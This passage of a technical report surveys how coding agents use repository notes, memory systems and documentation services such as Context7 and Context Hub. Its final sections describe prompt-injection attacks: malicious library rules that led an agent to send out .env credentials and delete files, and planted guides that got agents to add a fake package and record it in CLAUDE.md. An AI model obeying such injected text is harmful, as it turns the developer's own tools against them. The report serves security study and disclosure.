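The last line requires every number in the first set to also be in the second. If an agent deletes type 3, the test fails, even if the agent never read the rule. The test takes up no context until it fails or the agent opens it.

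The test also covers less than the sentence does. If someone reuses the number 3 for a different type of field, the test passes, but the program will misread old records. An agent could also make a failing test pass by deleting 3 from the first set, so the explanation should stay beside the test as a comment.

UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of course slides, recommends using a test or other automatic check for any fact that a repository can enforce, and keeping AGENTS.md for what an agent must know in every session before it acts. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) suggests pairing a written rule with an automatic check whose error message repeats the rule, so that agents see the rule when they break it. Neither source measures whether agents work better this way.

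### Findings that come with their own check

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related design, *AECP*, by having teams of agents build Python projects from written requirements. The agents could not message each other and instead published findings, each with a claim and a scope (the code it concerns). In one illustration, an agent discovers that `getUserProfile` returns `None` if the user doesn't exist. When another agent opens that function, the harness adds the finding to the tool's output.

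A finding can also have an executable witness, a few lines of code that test the claim. Copilot's agents have to read and judge the cited code themselves, but here the harness runs the check:

- If the witness passes, the harness marks the finding as checked.
- If the witness runs but its test fails, the harness rejects the finding.
- If the setup fails before the test can run, or there is no witness, the finding circulates with the label "unchecked".

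An agent that doubts a finding can flag it, which makes the harness run the witness again. Witnesses can contain only simple operations, such as importing a module, calling a function or looking for an attribute, so they can't test many claims about behaviour.

In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, the witness check rejected 14 percent of the findings that agents tried to publish. Of the findings delivered to other agents, 71 percent were checked. A language model judged that the recipients used 36 percent of all delivered findings, and 88 percent of the used ones were checked. Out of every 100 delivered findings, the rates of use were therefore:

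checked: 36 × 0.88 = 31.7 used out of 71, or about 45 percent

unchecked: 36 × 0.12 = 4.3 used out of 29, or about 15 percent

Agents used checked findings about three times as often as unchecked ones. They may have trusted the label, or the findings that are easy to test may also be the most useful.

Across five models and three benchmarks, AECP's projects passed an average of 52.1 percent of their tests, compared with 47.1 percent for a single agent, which used fewer tokens. AECP also did 28.2 percent better, in relative terms, than teams that exchanged ordinary messages. These gains come from the whole design, including checks on how the agents' modules fit together, so they don't show what the witnesses contributed. The findings also only had to stay true for one build.

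Removing messages stopped a compromised agent from passing malicious instructions to its teammates in all 20 test cases. Xue and colleagues caution that they did not test instructions hidden in findings or in shared code.

### Knowledge attached to the function it describes

*Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) focuses more on what happens after the code changes. Developers attach a short record to an important function. In Gao's example, the record for a function that calculates a discount gives the rule that VIP customers get 10 percent off orders above 100, along with the test to run.

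The software stores fingerprints of the function, the description, its conditions and the details of the test. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and any edit to the text changes it. If a fingerprint no longer matches the one from the last successful validation, the software marks the record as stale until someone validates it again.

Gao attached 17 records to functions in three small Python libraries and made 50 deliberate changes to the functions, descriptions or tests. The software flagged all 50 and raised no false alarms after 17 unrelated edits in the same files. A plain-text copy of the same rules flagged none, because plain text can't detect changes. However, the software flags harmless edits to a function as well as important ones. The function's fingerprint also doesn't change when someone edits another function that it calls, although a test may catch the resulting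 problem.

Plain text informed the agent at least as well as Gao's records did. When a model had to choose the tests for a planned change, it named exactly the right ones in 11 of 11 tasks with written rules, in 9 of 11 with the records, and in only 1 of 11 with the test information hidden from the records. Gao therefore suggests generating the written rules from the records, so that agents would have readable text and the team would know when that text needs attention.

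### How long findings stay true

*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) measured how well agents' observations last. Coding agents constantly run small commands to learn things such as which options a tool accepts, and the harness logs the output. In October 2026, Monperrus reran a random sample of 400 such commands from eight months of one developer's logs.

The replay gave no useful answer in 291 cases, mostly because the restricted test environment blocked the command or lacked something the command needed. In the other 109, what the agent had learned was still true 78 times, or 71.6 percent. In the remaining 31, it was no longer true because someone had upgraded a tool, a data file had grown or the code had changed. With only 109 cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 62 to 79 percent.

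| Age of the observation | Still true |
|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 8 of 12 |
| 30 to 90 days | 31 of 40 |
| Over 90 days | 39 of 57 |

Older observations did no worse than newer ones overall, though the youngest group is tiny. Monperrus concludes that facts become false through specific events, such as an upgrade, rather than gradual decay. If so, rechecking entries after an upgrade should work better than deleting them after a fixed number of days.

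These percentages don't directly measure the accuracy of a knowledge store. The sample includes passing details that no agent would save, such as a file's size. It also leaves out every command that needed the network, and outside services can change without notice.

Monperrus also looked for tests in 41 repositories written entirely by agents and found none in 33 of them. Five test suites ran and passed, up to seven weeks after the last commit. Monperrus takes this as evidence that knowledge written as code stays valid while raw observations change. The comparison is weak because the five suites were small and nobody had edited the code since, so they were unlikely to fail.

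### Agents that repeat one another's mistakes

Without an executable check or a human reviewer, a finding is only as reliable as the agents that wrote and reviewed it. If an agent documenting Meta's pipeline wrongly concluded that a field was optional, a critic that compared the draft only with that agent's notes would not catch the error. Code written from the documentation could then look like evidence for the error, as with the mistaken logging convention in Copilot's store.

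Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this kind of loop error reproduction. A wrong rule shapes an agent's work, and another agent derives the same rule from the record of that work. Deleting the first rule doesn't remove the second. They tested several kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Across three models, the average success rate was 49.0 percent with stored rules and 53.5 percent with only records of earlier attempts. The best design reached 59.9 percent by drawing new guidance from the records when a task needed it, then discarding that guidance. The results are consistent with error reproduction but don't prove that it caused the difference.

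Citations don't help if they lead back to another agent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes in systems where several agents write a research report together. Some agents passed on errors they had received from others, and one system's reports sometimes cited an agent's own notes instead of a source document.

False details in an agent's memory do less damage when the original evidence is still available. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers put false details into an agent's memory of a conversation that included images. This raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 points when other records or the original images still supported the right answer. The experiment did not involve code, but it supports linking each statement in a context file to source code, a test or a person's decision instead of to another agent's summary.

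At Amazon, engineers provide that outside evidence by answering the support requests that reveal gaps in the documentation, and a person approves every correction. For 35 requests, blinded judges compared the agent's answers from before and after the documentation was corrected, and preferred the later answer in 71.4 percent of cases. The sample is small, but the comparison tests whether correcting the documentation improved the answers, which a critic's score for the document cannot show.

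### Reasons and intentions

Tests can enforce a decision without explaining the reasons for it. Monperrus accepts that goals, values and the reasons for a choice can't be run as code, and puts them in comments beside it. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that some of a program's most important design ideas exist in its programmers' minds and can't be captured in its code or documentation. Monperrus replies that agents remember nothing between sessions, so those ideas have to be stored outside them, mainly in the code. This is a reason to write the ideas down for agents, but it doesn't show that all of them can be written down.

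Slides from UT Austin describe a bug on Windows that kept Python from finding a course's project folder. The obvious fix brought the bug back, and only a relative path worked. A test on Windows could detect the bug, but an agent wouldn't learn from it that the obvious fix had already failed. The team recorded this in HISTORY.md, which agents search when they need to know why the code is as it is.

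Tests also can't detect a change of intention. If the company in Gao's example decides to end the VIP discount but nobody edits the code, the fingerprints will still match and the test will pass. The test for deprecated field types can't show that the team has converted the last old records and no longer needs the rule.

Agents can't reliably recover such reasons later. Meta describes its context files as capturing knowledge that had existed only in engineers' heads, but the agents worked from the files in the repositories and could find only what had left some trace there. If an engineer never wrote a reason down, an agent could at best guess it, and the guess would look like any other line in the context file.

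## Memories of past tasks: tests on real repository histories

Agents can also draw on their past work in a codebase. If an agent fixed a login bug last month, the files it read, the fixes that failed and the one that worked might help with a similar bug today. Memory systems extract entries from records of past sessions and supply them to later ones. In autumn 2026, two groups of researchers tested this on real tasks from open-source projects. In *MemDev-Bench*, memory raised success slightly overall. In *VibeMemBench*, most combinations of model and memory system did no better than the same model without memory. Both groups found cases where agents failed because they applied an accurate memory to a task it didn't fit.

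### From a finished task to a later prompt

A trajectory is the full record of a session, including its commands, edits and test results. Chen, Liu and colleagues, who built MemDev-Bench, follow one trajectory through several memory systems. The task came from xarray, a Python data-processing library whose `where` operation keeps or replaces values according to a condition. The agent had to add an option, `keep_attrs`, to the standalone function `xarray.where` so that users could choose whether to keep metadata such as units. Arrays and datasets also had their own `where` methods, which always kept the metadata. The agent changed those methods too, and they began to lose metadata unless the user set the option. A test failed, the agent corrected the default, and all five tests passed.

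A-Mem, which Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, designed as a network of linked notes, handles this in four steps:

1. The harness tells the agent to save new findings, and the agent writes a note on what broke the methods and how it repaired them.
2. A language model adds keywords, tags and a one-sentence description, and A-Mem converts the whole note into a vector.
3. A-Mem finds the stored notes with the nearest vectors, and the model decides which to link to the new one. It may also rewrite the older notes' tags and descriptions, but not their original text.
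4. In a later session, the agent asks how `where` should treat attributes. A-Mem returns previews of the nearest notes, and the agent chooses which to read in full.

Mem0 leaves less to the agent. Its plug-in collects the user's prompts, the agent's replies, the names of changed files and error messages from failed commands, but not whole files or most tool output. A language model extracts short facts from this material, and Mem0 stores the ones it doesn't already have. The first substantial prompt of a new session triggers a search, and the plug-in adds the best matches to the context. In the original design, described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the model also chose whether to add each new fact as an entry, use it to extend an existing entry, delete an entry it contradicted or change nothing.

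Condensing a trajectory can remove the conditions under which a lesson holds. In the xarray example, a Mem0 entry might state that `where` should preserve attributes when `keep_attrs` is unspecified. The failed test concerned only the methods, but this wording also covers the standalone function. An agent that later worked on the function could apply the lesson there without evidence that it holds.

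Both systems were designed for conversations. Their original papers tested them on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about what the speakers said. Chhikara and colleagues, who work for the company behind Mem0, reported that it scored 26 percent higher than OpenAI's memory. These results are little evidence of how well either system would work for coding, because remembering that a user is vegetarian is easier than judging whether an old bug fix suits a new bug.

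### Building a history without the answers

Chen and colleagues started with 555 target tasks from 22 GitHub repositories, drawn from two versions of SWE-bench, Verified and Pro. For each target, they collected pull requests from the same repository and turned them into earlier tasks that an agent could attempt and tests could score, 4,869 in all. A language model labelled each earlier task by how much it would help with the target, and engineers checked every label. A strongly related task gives direct help, such as a fix for the same cause. A weakly related task gives only useful background, and an unrelated task gives no help, even if it changed the same file.

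Every earlier task had to be finished before the target's pull request was opened. Otherwise, the memory system could get credit for leaked information. For example, if developers fixed a date-parsing bug in March and copied the fix to an older version of the program in May, an agent that worked on the May task first could have the March answer in its memory. For the same reason, the researchers also removed earlier tasks whose solutions gave away the target's.

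An agent can also find answers online. With unrestricted web access and no memory, the agent solved 93.3 percent of the 344 Verified tasks, often by retrieving the original fix, but only 73.2 percent when the researchers blocked such sources. *XRepoSkill* (2026), which tests reusable skills for coding agents, describes the same risk in SWE-bench Pro, where the commit that fixed each issue is in the repository's public history.

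To limit costs, the main experiments used only the Verified tasks, all in Python. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of one of Anthropic's own models. Three runs without memory divided the targets into 133 that the agent failed at least twice and 211 that it solved at least twice. The researchers kept all of the first group and a sample of 50 from the second. For each target, the agent first worked through a history in date order while the memory system built its store:

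| History | Earlier tasks included | Number per target |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Strongly and weakly related tasks | 3–10 |
| Noisy | The same tasks plus unrelated ones | 7–21 |
| Repo | All related tasks plus other recent work in the repository | 13–35 |

The researchers then froze the store and ran the agent on the target three times. They also ran three fresh attempts without memory for comparison, because an agent retrying tasks chosen for its past failures tends to do better by chance alone.

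### Rescue and harm

As with Copilot's merge rate, a higher success rate can hide individual losses, so Chen and colleagues report two numbers. Rescue is the share of comparisons in which the agent fails without memory and succeeds with it, and harm is the share in which the opposite happens. They compare each of the three runs without memory with each of the three runs with it, which makes nine pairs per task. If k runs succeed without memory and m succeed with it, then for that task:

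rescue = (3 − k) × m / 9

harm = k × (3 − m) / 9

For example, if one of three runs succeeds without memory and two of three succeed with it, rescue is 4/9 and harm is 1/9. The difference, 3/9, equals the rise in the success rate from 1/3 to 2/3.

Averaged over the 133 usually failed tasks, A-Mem with relevant history had a rescue of 11.4 percent and a harm of 6.3 percent. The agent had solved 35.3 percent without memory, so its success rate with A-Mem was:

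35.3% + 11.4% − 6.3% = 40.4%

That is 161 successful runs out of 399, compared with 141 without memory.

A harm of 6.3 percent doesn't mean that memory caused that many failures. An agent's results vary from run to run, so some pairs would go from success to failure even if memory had no effect. The paper's counts imply that about 33 of the 133 tasks had mixed results in the fresh runs without memory. For a task with mixed results, pairing each of those runs with the other two gives six ordered pairs, and two of them go from success to failure. Comparing the no-memory runs with each other would therefore show a "harm" of about:

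33 × (2/6) / 133 ≈ 8%

A-Mem's harm is no higher than this, but its rescue is higher. The net gain of 5.1 points is therefore a better guide to A-Mem's average effect than the harm or rescue figure alone. The researchers had to read the trajectories to identify failures that memory had caused.

### Results across systems and histories

Chen and colleagues ran the same tests with A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS, Supermemory and Claude-Mem. The averages for the five systems are:

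| History | Usually failed tasks: rescue | Harm | Solved | Usually solved tasks: rescue | Harm | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 35.3% | – | – | 94.0% |
| Relevant | 11.7% | 7.1% | 39.9% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 94.9% |
| Noisy | 11.5% | 8.0% | 38.8% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 93.5% |
| Repo | 11.7% | 7.0% | 40.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 93.3% |

Memory could do little to improve results on tasks that the agent already solved 94 percent of the time. With noisy and repo histories, memory caused slightly more failures than it prevented on these tasks. But each system had only 150 runs per history, so a drop of 0.7 points in the success rate is about one run.

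The researchers conclude that unrelated history tends to increase harm, but the evidence is mixed. On tasks the agent usually failed, harm rose with the noisy history but was back to 7.0 percent with the longer repo history.

The table overstates how much memory would help on a typical mix of tasks, because the 50 usually solved tasks represent 211. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives these overall gains:

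relevant: (133 × 4.6 + 211 × 0.9) / 344 ≈ 2.3 points

noisy: (133 × 3.5 − 211 × 0.5) / 344 ≈ 1.0 point

repo: (133 × 4.7 − 211 × 0.7) / 344 ≈ 1.4 points

The choice of system mattered about as much. Given the repo history, the agent solved 42.6 percent of the usually failed tasks using Claude-Mem and 35.3 percent using MemOS, the same as without memory. The researchers also tried 29 other systems, once each, on 150 tasks. Success rates ranged from 46.0 to 52.7 percent, against an average of 47.8 percent without memory. One of them, a plain keyword-search database, scored 50.0 percent, which matched or beat 16 of the other 28.

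Memory rarely helped the agent find the right files. On 68 tasks that the agent always failed without memory, its attempts without memory still edited 74 percent of the files changed in the developers' fix. Only 2 of the 18 combinations of history and memory method raised that share, but in 16 of the 18 the agent's edits matched more of the fix line for line. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) reports a significant improvement in finding the right code when an agent can search recent commits, linked issues and summaries of frequently changed code. That memory was built for finding code, which may explain the difference.

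### True memories applied to the wrong task

To study the failures, Chen and colleagues took 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three fresh runs without memory. They read the trajectories in which it failed with memory and found 115 where a memory had visibly shaped the mistake. With five systems, three histories and three runs each, that is about 3.4 percent of 3,420 runs. The agent tended to treat a memory as the solution without reassessing whether it applied. The mistakes fell into four overlapping types:

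- The agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage of the program. This was the most common type.
- The memory relied on assumptions that did not hold for the new task.
- The agent made more changes than the task required.
- The agent kept to the remembered approach even when evidence in the new task contradicted it.

Agents made mistaken assumptions most often when they were given the relevant history. A similar past task can therefore still mislead an agent, perhaps because the similarity makes the differences easier to miss.

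An example from VibeMemBench shows how this can happen. The task, aiohttp-7907, came from aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, and the model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

1. Without memory, the agent concentrated on how the library should handle connection upgrades, and it solved the task in all four runs.
2. A-Mem's store contained a record of work on a different aiohttp issue. The record was 334 lines long and included that issue's bug report, steps to reproduce it and instructions.
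3. The search ranked this record first, and the test software put it into the prompt.
4. The agent turned to an error-handling block in `connector.py`, which the record discussed. A five-line note that the researchers knew to be useful for this task pointed to `client_reqrep.py` instead.
5. The agent failed in all four runs.

The record came from real work on the same project, so checking whether it was accurate would not have prevented the mistake. GitHub, which reported gains from memory in its own tests, has Copilot check each fact against the code it cites. That check would help here only if the agent also asked whether the old issue had the same cause as the new one. (An attacker could exploit the same habit with a planted record of past work.)

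Two models can also use the same memory differently. In another aiohttp task, a one-line entry described an earlier edit that was a mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the edit almost exactly, and its successes fell from two runs out of four to none. Kimi-K2.7-Code used only the file and function names as a starting point and found the real fault elsewhere, and its successes rose from one to four.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), which gave agents memories from other kinds of coding task, describes similar failures and another in testing. An agent given a memory of how an earlier agent checked its work can mistake superficial checks for sufficient ones and miss part of what the new task requires.

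### The cost of keeping everything

If summaries lose important details, an obvious alternative is to give the agent the complete trajectories. Chen and colleagues tested this by putting the whole history into the context in date order. On the usually failed tasks, it compared with A-Mem as follows:

| Memory and history | Steps per task | Input tokens per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem, relevant | 178.0 | 6.1 million | 40.4% |
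| Full trajectories, relevant | 141.7 | 16.3 million | 39.1% |
| A-Mem, repo | 183.8 | 6.5 million | 41.6% |
| Full trajectories, repo | 113.1 | 32.9 million | 39.6% |

A step here is one response from the model. With full trajectories the agent searched and read less, presumably because it could see from the earlier sessions which files to open and which attempts had failed. But the model receives the whole history again at every step, so it processed five times as many input tokens with the repo history as with A-Mem, even though it took 38 percent fewer steps. Whether that saves money depends on what the provider charges for repeated input. The agent did not solve more tasks with the repo history. The comparison omits the tokens that a memory system uses to build its store.

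An agent may not build on its earlier work even when it can see it. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the complete source of functions the agents had written in earlier sessions. The agents reused those functions about as often as agents with no memory did.

### VibeMemBench's matched runs

VibeMemBench compared runs that differed only in memory, keeping the task, model, tools and limits the same. It has 111 target tasks from 90 repositories in nine programming languages, and provides 3,634 earlier trajectories to learn from.

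They kept a task only if some earlier experience had helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash solve it. For each task they stored the most helpful combination as a short verified note, which states the type of bug, its cause, the fix and a lesson. They then gave the notes to five other models. Separately, they let four memory systems build entries from the same histories, and inserted the single best match into the prompt before the agent started. Each figure below comes from 444 runs, four per task:

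| Model | No memory | Verified note | Mem0 | SimpleMem | MemoryOS | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 53.2% | 57.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | 68.0% | 69.6% | 66.0% | 65.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | 80.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

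The verified notes raised success for four of the five models, by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, but all the confidence intervals include zero. Eleven of the twelve combinations of model and memory system did worse than no memory, though only the drop for Mem0 with GLM-5 has an interval that excludes zero. Across all twelve combinations, there were 127 fewer successes in 5,328 runs than without memory, a drop of 2.4 percentage points.

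As a control, the researchers inserted a passage about everyday matters, such as a cat sleeping on a sofa. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the passage lowered success by 3.4 points, nearly as much as Mem0 (4.3) and A-Mem (4.0) did. It also cut GLM-5's average number of steps from 77.1 to 69.3, so a shorter run doesn't by itself show that a memory was useful.

The researchers attribute 69 percent of the failing cases to the form of the entry. The search had usually found relevant history, but the entry left out the fix or buried it in a long transcript. Two other models that reviewed the cases often disagreed about the exact category, but both attributed most of the failures to the supplied entry. In a follow-up on 62 cases, deleting lines that looked like instructions helped, but deleting the same number of other lines at random helped almost as much. The researchers conclude that the harm comes from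 the amount of text. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because they selected cases that had failed and didn't rerun them with the unedited entries.

They also recommend supplying memories only when a model is likely to fail without them, because memory lowered success on tasks the model had solved in all four attempts. But scores on those tasks could only stay the same or fall. The irrelevant passage produced a similar pattern: across three models, there were 44 fewer successes on tasks with a perfect score and 23 more on the rest. The advice may still be sound, but this comparison exaggerates the evidence for it.

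### Why the two benchmarks differ

A-Mem and Mem0 raised success on tasks that agents usually failed in MemDev-Bench, but lowered success for every model that used them in VibeMemBench. The two research groups connected these systems to the agent differently, which partly explains the results. In MemDev-Bench, the agent wrote its own A-Mem notes, searched when it needed to and chose which notes to open. In VibeMemBench, A-Mem stored each message of a trajectory as a separate record, and the agent automatically received one record. A fragment of tool output without its context may be less useful than a written note or a complete trajectory.

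The mix of tasks also affects the results. MemDev-Bench's gains were mostly on tasks the agent usually failed, and its overall gain of one to two points is small enough that a different model or set of tasks could reverse it. MemDev-Bench also used the same model for the earlier work and the target task, while VibeMemBench used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the earlier work and other models for the target tasks.

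VibeMemBench included only tasks for which an earlier experience was known to help at least one model. This should have favoured memory, which makes the memory systems' poor results more striking. But the verified notes had an unfair advantage over the memory systems, because the model that wrote each note had already seen the description of the target task.

Better-written entries might close some of the gap. *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (2026) trained a small model to turn trajectories into useful memories. This raised success by 2.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 4.0 points on Java tasks, although the training included no Java.

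### The models tested and the researchers' ties

Neither benchmark tested a Claude or GPT model on the target tasks. MemDev-Bench used Claude Code only as the harness, and VibeMemBench left both families out because of the cost. The results therefore don't show how the strongest models would do. A stronger model might be better at recognising that a memory doesn't apply. It would also solve more tasks unaided, so there would be fewer tasks where memory could help and more where it could cause a failure. In VibeMemBench, the benefit of the verified notes didn't rise or fall steadily with a model's success rate, so extrapolating from these five models would be guesswork.

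*Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) reports that its system, MemCoder, performed comparably to the best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in January 2026. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the agents also differ in other ways.

MemDev-Bench has twelve authors, four of whom work at MemoraX AI, which Preqin's *MemoraX AI* describes as a developer of personalised memory technology for large models. None of the systems tested is a product under that name, but the company has a commercial interest in the finding that memory can help and that existing systems fall short. VibeMemBench comes partly from Alibaba, and one of the models it tested is from Alibaba's Qwen family.

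## Library documentation from outside services: Context7 and Context Hub

Coding agents also need to know how to use the outside libraries a project depends on. A language model learns this from its training data, so if a library changes after training, the model may keep writing code for the old version. Context7 and Context Hub address this by giving agents documentation on request. Both take text from outside contributors, and in 2026 security researchers showed how an attacker could use such text to make agents act against the developers they work for.

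### How often models get libraries wrong

In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write a program that uses LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, to answer questions about a PDF. Three of the program's import statements, the lines that load library code, didn't work with the current version of LangChain because it had moved the components to other packages.

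They then gave five models 300 tasks that involved fast-changing Python frameworks. GPT-5 made 168 library errors on its own, such as outdated or invented imports. With a system that looked up documentation, checked the code and sent it back for correction, it made 104. An experiment with DeepSeek-V3 shows how much of the improvement came from the documentation:

| Setup | Library errors | Correct files |
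|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 196 | 71% |
| System without documentation | 177 | 75% |
| Full system | 114 | 83% |

The analysis and checking steps alone removed 19 errors, and adding documentation removed another 63. A file counts as "correct" if it compiles and uses its libraries properly, even if the program doesn't do its job. Majdoub and colleagues chose frameworks that change unusually often, so models probably make fewer such errors with stable libraries.

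A model can have the right page in its context and still write code for the old version of a library. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models on 270 changes made to Python libraries after the models' training data ended. Of the examples that tried to use the new version, 42.55 percent ran successfully when the models received only a short description of the change, and 66.36 percent did when they received full documentation. The models did worse on functions whose parameters or results had changed than on entirely new ones, possibly because they fell back on the usage they had learned in training. For one model, CodeLlama-13B, adding documentation lowered the share that ran on those changed functions from 42 to 14 percent. Asking models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the overall rate by about 11 percentage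 points.

Newer models seem to make better use of documentation. Google tested a "skill", a short set of instructions with links to its official documentation, on 117 tasks that used its Gemini programming tools. The skill raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 28.2 to 96.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. A later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed more than 70 percent without the skill, partly because its training data was more recent, but still needed it to reach 90 percent (Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*). Retraining therefore narrows the gap in a model's knowledge of a library, but the library's next change can widen it again.

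### From a library's name to text in the context

Context7, which the company Upstash operates, builds its index from repositories and websites that anyone can submit. If an agent needs to know how to use hooks in React, a library for building user interfaces, the lookup goes like this:

1. The agent calls a tool named `resolve-library-id` with the name "react" and a description of what it needs.
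2. Context7 returns a list of matching libraries. Each has an identifier, a description, the number of code snippets, the available versions and two scores. The source reputation rates the organisation behind the library, and the benchmark score rates how well the documentation answers common questions.
3. The model chooses an entry, such as `/facebook/react`. The tool's description, which Glama reproduces, asks it to consider the name, relevance, amount of documentation and both scores.
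4. The agent calls `query-docs` with that identifier and a question. Context7 runs a vector search, reranks the results and returns the best passages as text.

In *Context7 Without Context Bloat* (Josh and Akar), Upstash reports that reranking on its own servers cut the average returned text from about 9,700 tokens to 3,300.

An impostor can exploit the third step. Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025) compares the official repository of Next.js, a web framework, with a clone. The clone had three more snippets, the same benchmark score and a description that called it the most "trustable" source. Upstash introduced the reputation score to tell such pairs apart, and the clone's score is "Low".

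The text in the index can also be out of date. When an agent requests an old entry, Context7 returns the existing text immediately and refreshes it in the background. If a little-used library releases a new version in June and no agent asks about it until December, the first agent to ask gets the documentation from before June, and later requests get the new text. If the library's repository disappears, Context7 keeps serving the last copy. According to Context7, the library's web page then shows a notice, but an agent that only calls the tools may never see it.

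### ContextCrush: instructions delivered with the documentation

Context7 lets a library's owner write "custom rules" for coding agents and sends them with the documentation. It allows up to 50 rules of 255 characters each, and one of its examples advises against writing API keys directly into code. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Noma found that the service delivered these rules exactly as owners had submitted them. Upstash was already scanning documentation snippets for prompt injection, but it didn't filter the separate field that held the rules.

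Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and attach rules to it. An attacker then only had to wait for someone's agent to look up that library. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes Noma's demonstration, in which an agent searched for `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords and keys. The agent sent their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, then deleted local files in a supposed cleanup.

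Context7's two tools only return text and can't read or delete a developer's files, so a developer who reviews them sees nothing dangerous. But the agent that receives the text usually has other tools that can open files, run commands and reach the network with the developer's permissions. The harm came from letting strangers write text that reached an agent with such tools.

The instruction hierarchy should offer some protection, because the rules arrive as tool output. But custom rules are meant to be followed, and an agent that ignored every instruction in tool output would also ignore legitimate advice on how to import a component. Limits on the agent's other tools still apply when it mistakes a malicious rule for a legitimate one. Without network access, for example, the agent in Noma's demonstration couldn't have sent the credentials anywhere.

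| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February | Noma reports the flaw to Upstash |
| 19 February | Upstash starts working on a fix |
| 23 February | Upstash deploys the fix |
| 5 March | Noma discloses the flaw publicly |
| 18 August | The flaw receives a public record as CVE-2026-75130 |

Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, scores Noma's finding 6.4 out of 10, or medium, although press reports called it "critical". The score comes from the security company VulnCheck; the database's own analysts had not added their own. It uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates harm to the flawed product separately from harm to other systems. For ContextCrush, the harm is rated "none" for Context7 and "high" for the systems connected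 to it, in this case developers' machines. The score also reflects that the attacker needs an account and that the victim's side has to make a request.

"Critical" fairly describes what could happen to a victim, while the lower number also reflects where the harm occurs and under what conditions. The separate ratings are more useful to a team than either label. Some secondary reports add to the confusion. Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026), for instance, gives the score as 9, which doesn't match the official record.

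Upstash now checks each new set of rules before Context7 uses it, and rejects rules that would make an agent act against its user, such as by reading credentials, sending data elsewhere or running downloaded scripts. If it rejects one rule, it applies none of the new set and also removes the library's existing rules. It also checks library names and descriptions, which agents see when they choose an entry. These measures address the attack that Noma demonstrated, but a rule that recommends installing one more package could look like ordinary advice. Upstash states in Context7's README that it can't guarantee the accuracy, completeness or security of the documentation.

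### False dependencies in Context Hub

*"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (Shmueli, 2026) tested that subtler kind of advice on Context Hub, an open-source registry that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng introduced in March 2026. Unlike Context7, which mostly indexes documentation that exists elsewhere, Context Hub collects guides meant for agents. Contributors submit the guides as pull requests on GitHub, and once a maintainer merges one, agents can fetch it through an MCP server. The registry had more than 1,000 documents at the time of the test.

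Shmueli wrote two integration guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects bank accounts to an app, and one for Stripe Checkout, which handles payments. Each guide listed an invented Python package alongside the real dependencies and included an instruction to record that package in CLAUDE.md as a project requirement. Shmueli kept the guides off the public registry and used Context Hub's own software to serve them from a local disk to Claude Code, which ran in an isolated container. Each guide was tested 10 times on every combination of three models and four levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 240 runs. A script searched the resulting files for the package's name.

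| Result, out of 40 runs each | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: package added to the dependencies and code | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Plaid: package added to CLAUDE.md | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Plaid: agent warned the user | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Stripe: package added to the dependencies and code | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Stripe: package added to CLAUDE.md | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Stripe: agent warned the user | 0 | 19 | 9 |

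Haiku, the smallest of the three models, added the package every time without a warning. Sonnet sometimes warned about the package but still added it in the same run. Opus never added it to the code or the dependency list, but wrote it into CLAUDE.md in 15 of the Stripe runs. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On the Stripe task, Opus changed CLAUDE.md in 1 of 10 runs at low effort, 6 of 10 at high effort and 4 of 10 at maximum effort.

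The change to CLAUDE.md may matter more than the change to the code, because later sessions load the false requirement as one of the project's own instructions. If the developer commits the file, colleagues' agents load it too.

No harmful code ran in the test, because the packages didn't exist. A real attacker could publish a package under the invented name, and a developer who then installed the project's dependencies could run the attacker's code.

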